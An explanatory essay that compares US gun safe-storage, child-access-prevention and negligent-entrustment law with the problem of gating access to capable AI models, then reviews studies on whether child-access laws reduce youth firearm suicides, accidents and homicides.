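# What gun safe-storage and negligent-entrustment law implies for controlling access to capable AI models

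## The two bodies of law and what it means to gate a model

American law has two main ways of holding people responsible when a dangerous thing they control reaches someone unfit to have it. The first is by statute. Safe-storage laws require gun owners to lock up or otherwise secure their guns, and child-access prevention (CAP) laws make an adult liable when a child gets, or could get, a gun the adult failed to secure. The second is the tort of negligent entrustment, which judges developed mostly in cases about cars and guns. Under it, a person who supplies a thing to someone likely to use it dangerously may owe damages to whoever gets hurt. In 2026 plaintiffs began to invoke this tort against companies that offer AI models, which raises the questions of who should be able to use a capable model and who is liable when the wrong person does.

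Two cases show how the bodies of law differ. In the first, a hypothetical, a parent keeps a loaded pistol in an unlocked bedside drawer and a child finds it. Giffords, a gun-control group, estimates that 6.7 million American minors live with at least one loaded, unlocked gun. The second case happened in Missouri. On June 25, 2012, according to the radio station KRCU's account of the court record, Janet Delana phoned the manager of Odessa Gun & Pawn and asked him not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun two days later, and she shot and killed her father, according to *Despite plea from mother, dealer sold gun to mentally ill daughter*, an account from Brady, the advocacy group that represented Delana. In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc.* (2016), the Supreme Court of Missouri unanimously let the mother's negligent-entrustment claim go forward.

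The parent failed to secure the gun against people unfit to have it. That was a mistake whether or not anyone knew that a particular child was reckless or depressed, because any child in the house, or a burglar, could have taken the gun from the drawer. The shop made a decision about one person, which was wrong because of what the manager had heard about her. Lawyers call such information notice. A lock would have fixed the parent's mistake but not the shop's, since the shop's business is handing guns to customers.

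### Negligence, crimes and lawsuits

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed a duty of care, meaning that the law required reasonable precautions to protect people in the plaintiff's position. The defendant must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The breach must have caused the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the breach and was a foreseeable result of it. The plaintiff must also have suffered actual damage.

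Causation is likely to be the main dispute in both cases, because another person's act comes between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. The parent can blame the child who pulled the trigger, and the shop the buyer. Negligent entrustment largely answers the shop's argument, because the buyer did the dangerous thing the shop had been warned about.

The tort also requires damage, so if the child plays with the pistol and puts it back uninjured, nobody can sue. A criminal statute can still apply to the parent. A prosecutor brings a criminal case for the state, must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and seeks a fine or a prison term. An injured person or a bereaved family brings a civil suit for money and need only show that their account is more likely true than not. A legislature has to define a crime in advance, whereas judges extend a tort from case to case. Everytown Law's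 *Negligent Entrustment Exception*, a guide for lawyers who sue the gun industry, counts an English shooting case of 1816 among the tort's foundations. Plaintiffs were able to try the same theory in a case about a chatbot without any change to a statute.

The same carelessness can lead to both kinds of case, and several states link the two. According to Giffords, violating Oregon's storage statute is only a civil infraction, but if the gun injures someone within two years, the court must find the owner negligent. Under this doctrine, called negligence per se, breaking the statute establishes carelessness, and the victim still has to prove causation and damage. Massachusetts lets the violation count as evidence of reckless conduct when a minor gets the gun and hurts someone. Connecticut goes furthest and makes the owner strictly liable, so the victim doesn't have to prove any carelessness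 beyond the breach of the storage rule.

Prosecutors do not always need a storage statute. After a 15-year-old killed four students at Oxford High School in Michigan in 2021, juries convicted both parents of involuntary manslaughter, an ordinary homicide offence, and each received at least ten years in prison. The Journalist's Resource's *Do child access prevention laws prevent gun violence* (2024) describes them as the first US parents held criminally liable for a mass shooting by their child. Michigan did not pass a storage law until 2023. Under that law, an owner faces up to 15 years in prison if a child uses their unsecured gun to kill someone.

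### What the storage statutes require

CAP laws vary along two lines: what the adult must have been thinking, and how far events must go before the adult is liable.

The laws differ in the state of mind they require of the adult. The stricter ones use a negligent-storage standard, which makes careless storage an offence even if the adult never meant the child to have the gun. The weaker ones use a reckless-provision standard, which covers only an adult who knowingly or recklessly gives a child a gun. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, explain in an analysis quoted by The Journalist's Resource that recklessness means the person knew of the risk, while negligence requires only that they "should have been aware." A parent who put a pistol in a drawer years ago and has not thought about it since is negligent but probably not reckless. Georgia's reckless-provision law forbids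 intentionally, knowingly or recklessly furnishing a pistol or revolver to a minor, and has no rule about locks. Because it covers only handguns, it would not have applied to the rifle used in the 2024 shooting at the state's Apalachee High School.

How far events must go is easiest to see in a table, which runs roughly from the broadest trigger to the narrowest.

| When the adult becomes liable | Example | Who must get, or be able to get, the gun |
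|---|---|---|
| The gun is unattended and unsecured | Oregon | No one in particular |
| A child is likely to get the gun | Minnesota | Under 18 |
| A child gets the gun | Texas | Under 17 |
| A child gets the gun and carries it in public or handles it threateningly | Florida | Under 16 |
| Someone gets the gun and injures or kills with it | Connecticut (criminal charge) | Anyone |
| The adult knowingly or recklessly supplies a handgun | Georgia | A minor |

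Florida's storage duty falls on anyone who leaves a loaded gun on premises they control and who "knows or reasonably should know" that a minor is likely to get it. The Florida Senate's *Safe storage of firearms required* (2023) requires that person to use a locked box, a trigger lock or a place that a reasonable person would think secure. Under the provision that Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 790.174* reproduces, a breach is punishable only if the minor gets the gun and either has it in a public place or handles it in a rude, careless, angry or threatening way.

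Iowa and Wisconsin protect only children under 14, so an adult there can leave a gun within reach of a troubled 15-year-old without breaking the CAP law. Most other states with CAP laws set the age limit at 18.

Penalties range from small fines to criminal convictions. California fines a first violation of its general storage rule up to $250 and a second up to $500, and treats a third as a misdemeanour. Illinois imposes civil fines, which require no criminal conviction, and ties the amount to the outcome: at most $500 for leaving the gun accessible, $1,000 if a minor or another barred person gets it, and $10,000 if that person injures someone or uses it in a crime.

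The usual defences follow from the purpose of the laws. Giffords lists storage in a locked container, access by a minor who broke into the house, and use for hunting, sport or farm work. California and Vermont also excuse the adult when the minor used the gun in self-defence. Because of the break-in exception, the adult is responsible under a typical CAP law for ordinary access but not for stopping a determined intruder.

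The number of states with such laws is 26 or 36, depending mainly on whether the count includes states that only forbid recklessly providing a gun. Giffords, a gun-control group, lists 26 states and the District of Columbia. *Which states have secure storage, also known as child access prevention, laws*, from Everytown, another gun-control group, lists the same 26 states. In July 2024, RAND counted 27 states and the District with negligent-storage laws, plus nine states that only forbid reckless provision. Missouri, which in 1981 passed what researchers regard as the first child access prevention law, is on neither gun-control group's list.

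Some statutes are hard to classify. Giffords says Vermont's law applies once a child is likely to gain access to a gun, and Maryland's only once a child has done so. Everytown says the reverse. Giffords puts Nevada's law in its broadest group, but iNFOnews' *Many states have laws intended to keep kids away from guns* summarises it as a ban on aiding or "knowingly permitting" a child to handle a gun, which sounds closer to reckless provision.

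States have recently been moving toward stricter storage laws. California's requirement to secure every gun at home that is not in use took effect on January 1, 2026, as did the Illinois rule. Giffords' *Gun Law Trendwatch* (2026) reports that Virginia now requires owners to lock any gun they are not carrying when they know that a minor or a person legally barred from having guns is in the residence. New York's legislature passed a bill extending the state's storage duty to all households, and the bill was awaiting the governor's signature in late summer. One reason for the trend is evidence that these laws work. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) found supportive evidence that they reduce firearm homicides and self-injuries among young people.

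There is no federal CAP or safe-storage law. Licensed dealers must supply a lock or similar device with every handgun, but the buyer does not have to use it. An owner who does use one is immune from certain lawsuits if somebody else takes the gun and commits a crime with it.

### What *Heller* left open

Storage rules also have a constitutional limit, though its exact position is unsettled. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment protects an individual right to keep guns for private purposes such as self-defence. It struck down the District's handgun ban and its storage rule, which required owners to keep guns unloaded and either disassembled or trigger-locked, except at places of business or during lawful recreation.

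The Court's reason was narrow. It read the rule as forbidding residents to unlock a gun even to defend themselves at home, which made self-defence impossible. Blocher (2024), in *Safe Storage and Self-Defense from Heller to Bruen*, thinks this reading was badly wrong. The District had told the justices that its law contained an implied exception for self-defence, as criminal laws generally do, and that it had never prosecuted anyone for unlocking a gun in an emergency. Blocher helped brief the case for the District, which lost, and he admits to worrying that his criticism is sour grapes. But his main point does not depend on who should have won. It concerns the harder question of whether the delay in unlocking a gun can itself be too great a burden, even if the law allows unlocking in an emergency. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Scalia pressed the District's lawyer on how long a trigger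 lock takes to open, imagining an owner fumbling for the lamp and reading glasses. The lawyer said three seconds in daylight, and the Court decided the case without saying how much delay is too much.

*Heller* therefore did not condemn storage laws as such. The majority said its analysis did not suggest that laws regulating gun storage to prevent accidents are invalid, and the lawyer who challenged the District's rule had told the Court he would not object to a true safe-storage law. Many current statutes avoid the defect the Court found because they exempt a gun the owner is carrying or has close at hand. It remains uncertain how courts should judge the burden on other gun owners. Since *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), a gun law has had to be consistent with the nation's historical tradition of regulation. That test steers judges toward old statutes and away from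 weighing the lives a storage law might save against the delay it causes in reaching a gun.

The justices avoided the practical question of how much trouble a lock may cause the people entitled to open it. That question applies to any lock, including one on software, even though the Second Amendment does not protect access to AI models.

### How people get access to a model

A deployer is whoever offers an AI model to users and can grant, limit or end their access. The deployer is often also the model's developer. A gate is any rule or mechanism that determines who may use a model or which of its capabilities they may use. What a gate can do depends heavily on how users access the model, and there are three common arrangements.

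Most people use a model through an app or website, usually with an account. The model runs on computers the deployer owns or rents, and every message passes through them. The deployer can scan conversations for signs of danger, keep a history, estimate the user's age, turn off features and close the account. These controls have gaps because some services let people chat without signing in, family members share accounts, and a person who loses one account can often open another with a new email address.

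Software companies more often use an application programming interface, or API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. The deployer still runs the model, can normally inspect the traffic, and can cut off a customer by cancelling the key that identifies it. But the deployer generally doesn't know who is typing. When a 14-year-old uses a homework app built on the model, the deployer receives a few requests among thousands under the app company's key. The app company may know that the user is 14, but it can control the model only through the settings the deployer provides. This split complicates any duty that depends on both knowing about the user and controlling the model.

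With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer sees none of the use. It can attach licence terms or take the file down, but it cannot recall the copies, and a user with modest skill can retrain a copy to remove its refusals. (If another company hosts the model behind an app, that company becomes a deployer with the usual powers over its own users, though not over anyone who downloads the file.)

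The gun comparison fits some of these arrangements better than others. Publishing weights is like selling a gun, which the shop can't control once the customer leaves. An app account is closer to renting a gun at a shooting range, where an attendant can watch and can take the gun back. A deployer that hosts its model has more control after granting access than either the parent or the shop, since it can still act if it learns that a user is dangerous. It also has a literal storage problem, because a thief who copies the weights gets everything a download would have provided.

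Both kinds of duty can therefore apply to one service. An age check at sign-up, like the lock on the drawer, restricts a whole class of people without any knowledge of the individual. Suspending a user who has described plans to hurt someone is based on what the provider knows about one person, like refusing the sale in Missouri.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that many state courts follow, offers a starting point for deciding whom the gates should concern. As Everytown Law sets out, its rule on entrustment covers people likely to use a thing dangerously because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise." Youth corresponds to minors. "Otherwise" has included gun buyers who were drunk, severely mentally ill or buying for a felon, and the counterpart for AI models is an adult whose conversations show that they are vulnerable or dangerous. Inexperience fits least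 well. It suggests users who want help with hazardous biology or computer intrusion but have shown neither the training nor the institutional setting to handle it safely, although in these fields an expert with bad intentions may be worse than a novice. For each group, the question is what a deployer must do before granting access, what it must do once it has reason to worry, and how much inconvenience everyone else should bear.

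## Whether child-access laws reduced youth suicides and accidents

About 600 Americans under 18 kill themselves with a gun each year. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Storing guns safely at home can reduce risk of youth suicide* (2022) counts nearly 15,000 suicides at ages 5 to 17 between 2011 and 2020, 40% of them with a firearm. Accidental shootings kill far fewer children, about 110 a year according to *Examining media reports of pediatric unintentional firearm injury deaths for prevention messaging*. Child-access prevention (CAP) laws are meant to reduce both. Most studies find that they do, at least where the law punishes careless storage. It is less clear how much of the reduction the laws caused, and a 2025 reanalysis suggests that the usual estimate of their effect on suicide is too high.

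### How researchers estimate the effect

Researchers can't assign gun laws to states at random, so they compare states that passed a law with states that did not, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose State A passes a storage law and State B doesn't. Over the next few years, annual firearm suicides per million teenagers fall from 50 to 40 in State A and from 60 to 54 in State B. The rate fell by 10 in State A and by 6 in State B, so the estimated effect of the law is 4 fewer firearm suicides a year per million teenagers.

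Most of the gun studies compare proportional changes instead. State B's rate fell by a tenth, so without the law we would expect State A's rate to have fallen by a tenth too, from 50 to 45. It fell to 40, which gives an incidence rate ratio of 40 divided by 45, or 0.89. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 0.89 means an 11% reduction. Each estimate comes with a 95% interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with the law having had no effect.

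A real study makes this comparison across all 50 states over decades and adjusts for factors such as unemployment, policing and other gun laws. It still assumes that the two groups of states would have followed parallel trends without the law. If gun ownership was falling faster in State A, or its legislature passed two other gun laws in the same session, the 11% includes those effects too.

### Accidental shootings

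Cummings and colleagues (1997) published the best-known early estimate. Using data from 1979 to 1994, they compared 12 states that passed child-access prevention laws with the rest of the country. They found that the laws cut accidental gun deaths among children under 15 by 23%, with a confidence interval of 6% to 37%.

Webster and Starnes (2000) then checked whether one state accounted for the result, using data up to 1997 that included 15 states with laws. Accidental deaths in Florida fell by about half after its 1989 law, while the other 14 states together showed no clear change. Hepburn and colleagues (2006) followed the deaths up to 2000 and also found an uneven effect. Azad, Monuteaux and colleagues (2020) reviewed this earlier work in *Child Access Prevention Firearm Laws and Firearm Fatalities Among Children* and singled out Florida and California as having significant reductions.

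The Florida result has at least two possible explanations. The law may have worked there because the penalty was severe, since Florida could prosecute some violations as felonies and few other states did. But legislatures also tend to act after a bad run of child shootings, and better years usually follow with or without a new law. It is hard to separate these explanations with only one state.

Results from the other 14 states are also inconclusive because accidental deaths are so rare. If 110 children die this way each year, an average state has about two such deaths. A law that prevented 23% of them would save one child there every two years, too few to distinguish from chance. Florida and California are large enough to detect a change.

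Azad and colleagues covered many more years, analysing all 13,967 gun deaths among children under 15 from 1991 to 2016. Twenty-five states had CAP laws for at least part of that period. Accidental deaths were 13% lower under negligent-storage laws, with a confidence interval of 1% to 24%. Under the strictest version, which applies whenever a child could get the gun, accidental deaths were 59% lower.

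These figures are less certain than they appear. The main comparison group mixed states that had no CAP law with states that only forbade reckless provision. When Azad and colleagues excluded the reckless-provision states, the estimated reduction in accidents shrank to 9%, and its confidence interval included no effect. The 59% estimate has a different problem, because accidental deaths that did not involve guns were also 14% lower in the states with the strictest laws. A gun-storage law can't prevent drownings or car crashes, so something else was making children in those states safer. This probably doesn't explain a drop as large as 59%, but it is a reason to doubt the very narrow interval around that estimate (49% to 68%).

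Official records of these deaths are also unreliable. When one child accidentally shoots another, the death is often recorded as a homicide, and Azad and colleagues cite an error rate of around 40% for accidental gun deaths. This may explain one of their more surprising findings, that gun homicides of children under 15 were 15% lower under negligent-storage laws, since some of those homicides were presumably mislabelled accidents. Cummings and colleagues had found no clear effect on homicide in this age group. Recording accidents as homicides doesn't change the total for all gun deaths, which was 13% lower, with an interval of 7% to 18%. That total is the most reliable figure available for children under 15.

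### Youth suicides

Webster and colleagues (2004) studied suicides from 1976 to 2001 and found that suicides by any method among 14- to 17-year-olds fell by about 8% (confidence interval 2% to 14%) after states passed CAP laws. But locked guns don't easily explain why suicides also fell among 18- to 20-year-olds, whom the laws don't cover, or why suicides without a gun fell about as much in that group as suicides with one.

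Lott and Whitley (2001) studied 15 states with child-access laws, using crime data from 1979 to 1996. They found no reduction in accidental deaths or youth suicides, and they reported that homicides, rapes, robberies and burglaries increased. Opponents of storage laws still argue that a locked gun is no help against an intruder. According to Anderson, Sabia and Tekin (2018), in *Child Access Prevention Laws and Juvenile Firearm-Related Homicides*, a later critique by Pepper showed that the crime results changed with the choice of statistical model and that some of the reported estimates could not be reproduced. But Pepper's critique doesn't show that the laws prevented suicides.

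More recent estimates for gun suicide are similar to one another. Azad and colleagues found 12% fewer gun suicides among children under 15 in states with negligent-storage laws. When they compared those states only with states that had no CAP law, the difference fell to 8%, with an interval that included no effect. Kivisto and colleagues found 13% fewer among 14- to 18-year-olds from 1991 to 2017.

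MacAllister, Miller and Swanson (2025) noticed a problem in the Kivisto results in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*. Gun suicides among adolescents were 13% lower under CAP laws, but adolescent suicides by other methods were also 9% lower, and gun suicides among adults were 6% lower. Storage laws don't restrict other methods, and if some teenagers who couldn't reach a gun had turned to another method, those suicides would have gone up. So the states probably also differed in some way that lowered suicide in general and that the original study had not adjusted for.

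In epidemiology, a negative control is an outcome that a policy should leave unchanged, so any apparent effect on it measures bias. Dividing the main ratio by the control's ratio corrects for that bias. The ratio for adolescent gun suicide was 0.87, a 13% reduction. Dividing it by 0.913, the ratio for other adolescent suicides, gives 0.95, a 5% reduction. Using adult gun suicide as the control, with a ratio of 0.944, gives 0.92, an 8% reduction. The intervals for both corrected estimates include no effect.

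This correction could be too large. Some adults live with guns that belong to someone else, and locking those guns up may protect them too, so part of the adult decline may be a real effect of the law. Preventing a gun suicide might also prevent imitative suicides by other methods. MacAllister and co-authors reply that any such spillover should be much smaller than the direct effect, but 9% is not much smaller than 13%. The 9% is uncertain, with an interval from about 1% to 16%. When they repeated the calculation across that interval, the corrected effect ranged from zero to a 15% reduction.

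The direction of the correction is persuasive, but the exact 5% figure deserves little weight. A small effect is also consistent with surveys in which about half of gun owners don't know whether their state has a child-access prevention (CAP) law.

### Careless storage and reckless provision

The two legal standards seem to differ in their effects. Azad and colleagues found no change in child gun suicides, accidents, homicides or total child gun deaths under reckless-provision laws. Under negligent-storage laws, the reduction was larger where liability was broader. Total child gun deaths were 9% lower where the adult is liable only if the child uses the gun, 13% lower where the child has to get hold of it, and 28% lower where the adult is liable if the child could get hold of it.

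The negative-control test weakens this apparent dose-response pattern, which epidemiologists would regard as a sign of a real effect. Deaths that did not involve guns were also lower, by 5% under the narrowest laws and 15% under the broadest. Dividing the gun-death ratios by the non-gun ratios, as MacAllister and co-authors did for suicide, leaves reductions of roughly 4% for the narrowest laws and 15% for the broadest. The order is unchanged, but the original 28% estimate for the broadest laws was already very uncertain, with an interval from 1% to 48%, and after the correction the interval would include no effect.

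Homicides by juveniles provide better evidence for the difference between the standards. Anderson and colleagues used FBI reports that record the offender's age, which earlier crime studies lacked. They counted gun homicides by 12- to 17-year-olds from 1985 to 2013, a period in which 26 states and the District of Columbia adopted either kind of CAP law. Their simplest model gave a 31% reduction. The estimate fell to 25% when they adjusted for state characteristics and other gun laws, and to 19% when they allowed each state its own long-run trend. States with negligent-storage laws accounted for the effect.

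Anderson and colleagues also ran the checks that the suicide studies fail. Gun homicides by adults did not change after the laws passed, and neither did juvenile homicides without a gun. Juvenile gun homicides were not already falling faster in the years just before a law took effect. These results are what we would expect if the laws kept guns away from teenagers and did little else. The main weakness is that police can report an offender's age only when they know who the offender was.

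It makes sense that reckless-provision laws would do less, since many more parents leave a gun in a drawer than hand one to a child knowing it is dangerous. The finding is still tentative, because states that chose the weaker standard differ from the others in many ways, and their laws may have had an effect that went undetected.

### Deaths at all ages

A team at RAND has studied the broader question of whether CAP laws change the number of gun deaths in the whole population. *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws* (Schell, Cefalu and colleagues, 2020) uses changes in state law from 1970 to 2016. The team used a predictive model instead of difference-in-differences. The model predicts each state's death rate from its recent death rates and its characteristics, then measures how far the actual rate departs from the prediction in the years after a law.

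The team chose this kind of model after testing the alternatives on simulated laws. In one test, described in *Estimating effects within nonlinear autoregressive models*, Cefalu, Schell and colleagues (2021) took the real death counts, picked 15 states at random, pretended that each had passed a law, and altered the later counts by a known amount. Then they checked which models could recover that amount. When the simulated law cut deaths by about 10%, a simple version of the model estimated the effect at about 1% and detected it in 42% of trials. The best version's estimate was nearly exact, and it detected the effect in 91% of trials.

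RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020) estimates that real CAP laws reduce gun deaths by 6%, with a 97% probability that they reduce them at all. That probability comes from Bayesian statistics, which combine a starting assumption with the data to calculate how likely it is that an effect exists. Cefalu and colleagues reran a simplified version of the analysis with two models. The older model gave a ratio of 0.937 with an interval that just included 1, and the newer one gave 0.930 with an interval that just excluded it. These results are practically the same, which is a good reason not to give much weight to which side of 1 an interval ends on.

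Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, extended the data to 2019, added more types of law, and registered their methods in advance. They began by assuming that any single law was equally likely to raise or lower deaths and unlikely to change them by more than about 20%. The overall estimate for CAP laws remained a 6% reduction in deaths, with a 98% probability that the laws reduced them.

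However, the breakdown by type of death is odd. Gun homicides fell by 9% and gun suicides by only 2%, with an 80% probability that suicides fell at all. In 2020, the same team found similar effects on both. A small effect on suicide at all ages is plausible, because most adults who die by gun suicide can open their own gun safe. The homicide figure is harder to explain, because adults commit most gun homicides. A law about children's access would have to work partly through an indirect route, such as making guns harder to steal.

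The table gives the main estimates. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

| Study | Deaths counted | Years | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues | Accidental shootings, under 15 | 1979–1994 | 0.77 (0.63–0.94) |
| Webster and colleagues | All suicides, 14–17 | 1976–2001 | 0.92 (0.86–0.98) |
| Azad and colleagues | Accidental shootings, under 15 | 1991–2016 | 0.87 (0.76–0.99) |
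| Azad and colleagues | Gun suicides, under 15 | 1991–2016 | 0.88 (0.80–0.98) |
| Kivisto and colleagues | Gun suicides, 14–18 | 1991–2017 | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) |
| MacAllister and co-authors, corrected by other youth suicides | Gun suicides, 14–18 | 1991–2017 | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |
| MacAllister and co-authors, corrected by adult gun suicides | Gun suicides, 14–18 | 1991–2017 | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) |
| Schell and colleagues (2024) | All gun deaths, all ages | 1979–2019 | 0.94 (0.89–1.00) |
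| Schell and colleagues (2024) | Gun suicides, all ages | 1979–2019 | 0.98 (0.93–1.03) |
| Schell and colleagues (2024) | Gun homicides, all ages | 1979–2019 | 0.91 (0.83–1.00) |

### Laws that arrive together

States that pass storage laws tend to pass other gun laws as well, so it is hard to separate the laws' effects. In 2024, Schell and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of whole packages of laws. They found that a state with restrictive laws on buying, storing and carrying guns could expect 20% fewer gun deaths than a state with none of them, with a 99% probability of some reduction. They are much more confident about the package than about most of its parts. The package estimate assumes that each law has the same proportional effect whatever other laws are in force, and states have made too few separate changes to test this.

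Simpler comparisons can't separate the effects of different laws. *State Gun Laws and Firearm-Related Homicides and Suicides, 2017-2022* compares states with stronger and weaker laws over a single period. States with stronger consumer and child-safety laws had fewer gun suicides, but the correlation was nearly as strong for laws on investigating gun crimes, which have no obvious way of preventing suicide. The more likely explanation is that states with many gun laws of any kind also have fewer guns, and perhaps other advantages.

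A widely reported 2025 study has the same limit. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, grouped states by how permissive their gun laws were and tracked child gun deaths after the Supreme Court applied the Second Amendment to state and local governments in 2010. They found over 7,400 more deaths than expected in the permissive states. The Harvard Gazette's *Youth gun deaths rise in states that relaxed laws* (2025) attributes 6,029 of these to the most permissive group. Rates held steady or fell in strict states. Homicides and suicides without guns did not show similar changes, so the study passes a negative-control check. It is good evidence that gun laws as a whole matter for children, but it provides little evidence about storage laws in particular.

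Gun ownership is the most worrying alternative explanation for the suicide findings. RAND (2026) reports that household gun ownership accounts for 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states. If ownership was already declining in the states that passed CAP laws, gun suicides would have declined there anyway. Both Azad's team and Schell's adjusted for ownership, but nobody has good yearly survey data for every state. Azad's team used a proxy built from hunting licences and the share of suicides that involve a gun. That share depends partly on the outcome they were trying to explain, so the adjustment could hide part of a real effect or leave some bias in place.

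### RAND's ratings

The fullest review of this research is RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy*, whose fifth and last planned edition came out in January 2026. It draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, summarises the ratings for CAP laws. For each of the three outcomes among children and adolescents, the evidence that the laws reduce deaths or injuries gets the same grade:

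- firearm suicide: supportive
- unintentional shootings: supportive
- firearm homicide: supportive

"Supportive" is RAND's top grade, above "moderate", "limited" and "inconclusive". Rosanna Smart, who co-directs the project, told Governing that it means "a relatively large number of studies with consistent and precise findings." RAND looks for at least three studies that have no serious flaws, point the same way, and together use at least two independent sets of data. No other type of gun law has as strong a record across these outcomes.

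The grade reflects confidence in the direction of an effect, not its size. MacAllister and co-authors note that the suicide and homicide studies behind RAND's 2024 ratings gave ratios from 0.24 to 0.90, or reductions of 10% to 76%. Agreement between studies is also less reassuring if they share a bias, as three studies would if they all missed the same difference between states. Neither RAND's 2024 review nor the studies in it explicitly used negative controls to correct for this, and the fifth edition covers research only up to the end of 2024, so it does not include the MacAllister paper.

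Gun-rights advocates object instead to the project's funding. Williams, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, argues that its conclusions were predictable because the money comes from Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of Laura and John Arnold. RAND discloses the funding. The objection is a reason to check the work, which anyone can do because Schell and colleagues have published their data and code. The more damaging criticism has come from MacAllister and co-authors, who support secure storage and want better ways to promote it.

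### How many deaths the laws prevent

The evidence is strongest that negligent-storage laws reduce gun deaths among children under 15 and gun homicides by teenagers. The finding on children's deaths doesn't depend on how coroners classify them, and the finding on homicides passes its negative-control tests. The laws probably also reduce accidental shootings, but estimates of the size of that effect rest on few deaths and, in the early studies, largely on Florida. A reduction in adolescent gun suicide is plausible, but half or more of the published effect may come from other differences between states. There is no good evidence that reckless-provision laws have a measurable effect.

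The evidence on suicide by all methods is even weaker. If the laws prevent 5% of youth gun suicides, and guns account for 40% of youth suicides, the total falls by only 2%, even if nobody switches to another method. None of these studies could reliably detect a change that small. The 8% drop that Webster and colleagues found is probably too large for a storage law alone to have caused.

In deaths per year, the effects on children are modest. Azad and colleagues estimated that 1,230 deaths over their 26-year period, about 47 a year, were due to some states having no negligent-storage law. They attributed 3,929 deaths, about 150 a year, to states lacking the strictest kind of law, but that number relies on the uncertain 28% estimate. For gun suicides under 18, a 13% reduction from a base of 600 a year would mean about 80 fewer deaths, and the corrected estimates of 5% and 8% would mean 30 to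 50 fewer. For accidents, 13% of 110 is about 14. Many states already have such laws, so extending them to the rest would prevent fewer deaths than these suicide and accident calculations suggest.

The estimate for all ages is far larger. Around 39,000 Americans a year were dying from gunshots when Schell and colleagues published their first paper, and 6% of that is about 2,300. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2025) cites just over 11,500 child gun deaths from 2019 to 2023, which is also about 2,300 a year. For the 6% to be right, CAP laws would have to prevent as many deaths as there are children killed by guns, and most of the people saved would have to be adults. That could be true if locked guns are harder to steal or if locking them up protects other adults in the house, but it seems more likely that something else that changed in the same states caused part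 of the 6% reduction.

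## Why blocking access works, and when people find another route

A storage law prevents a death only if several things happen. Gun owners have to hear about the law, or be influenced by it some other way, and lock up guns they would otherwise have left out. The lock has to keep a child from getting the gun. Then the child has to survive, either because the crisis passes or because whatever they try instead is less likely to kill them. Public-health researchers call this approach means restriction, which makes a method of harm harder to reach without changing the person's wish to use it. The standard objection is substitution, meaning that people blocked from one method will reach the same harm by another.

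The evidence is weakest for the early steps, which may be why the laws' measured effects are small even though locking guns seems to protect children well.

### From the law to the lock

Many gun owners don't know what the law requires. *Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households* (Rowhani-Rahbar, Haviland and colleagues, 2021) compared survey answers from 2019 with the statutes. In states with a child access prevention (CAP) law, only 36.7% of gun owners correctly said their state had one, and 15.3% thought it did not. The 36.7% probably overstates how many knew, since some were presumably guessing: 18.1% of owners in states without such a law also believed they had one.

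A CAP law might influence gun owners who have never heard of it. Schell, of the RAND team, suggested to Connecticut Public (2020) that a law may lead dealers to sell a lock with the gun and may change how people talk about storage. If so, states with CAP laws should have more locked guns.

*Child Access Prevention Laws and Firearm Storage* (2022) found that, after adjustment for other differences, owners in states with negligent-storage laws were no more likely to lock their guns than owners elsewhere. In *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US*, Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2026) analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,264 owners. Child access prevention (CAP) laws as a whole were not clearly linked to safer storage after adjustment, but owners in states with the strictest laws were less likely to keep a gun loaded and unlocked. When they split the sample by county, CAP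 laws were linked to safer storage only in the least socially vulnerable counties. Both studies compare owners at a single point in time, so they can't rule out that strict laws pass in states where people already lock their guns.

National storage habits don't show much influence from the laws either. *Firearm Storage in US Households With Children* (Miller and Azrael, 2022) found that 44% of gun-owning parents kept every gun locked and unloaded in 2021, up from 29% in 2015. By 2026 the figure had fallen to about 35%, according to a survey reported in Michigan Public's *About 7 million kids live in a home with a loaded and unlocked gun* (2026). The share with at least one gun both loaded and unlocked fell from 21% to 15%, then rose back to 21%, while the number of states with storage laws grew. The 2026 survey covered fewer than 900 parents, so some of the change could be noise. It also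 found that parents of teenagers were less careful than parents of younger children, although teenagers are at higher risk of suicide.

### From the lock to the child

The main evidence that locks protect children comes from a case-control study by Grossman and colleagues (2005), *Gun Storage Practices and Risk of Youth Suicide and Unintentional Firearm Injuries*. They compared guns with which someone under 20 had shot themselves, or accidentally shot another person, with guns in homes that had children but no shooting. The odds that a gun was locked were about 73% lower for the guns in the shootings than for those in the comparison homes.

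Parents who lock their guns may also supervise their children more closely, so the lock may not be the only reason their children are safer. Miller, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide*, reduced this problem by studying only people who had guns at home and died by suicide, and comparing those who used a gun with those who used another method. Their data came from interviews with relatives of Americans who died in 1993. The sample included 50 people aged 15 to 20 whose household storage was known. All seven who used another method came from homes where every gun was locked. Of the 43 who used a gun, 26 had an unlocked gun at home. If storage were unrelated to the choice of method, a split this uneven would occur about once in 300 times.

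But everyone in that study died. The pattern suggests that locks kept some teenagers away from guns, though it would look much the same if those teenagers had all then died by another method. Locks also failed often, since 17 of the 43 young people who used a gun lived in homes where relatives said all the guns were locked.

Among adults, Miller and colleagues found no relationship between locking and method. The simplest explanation is that the adults had the key.

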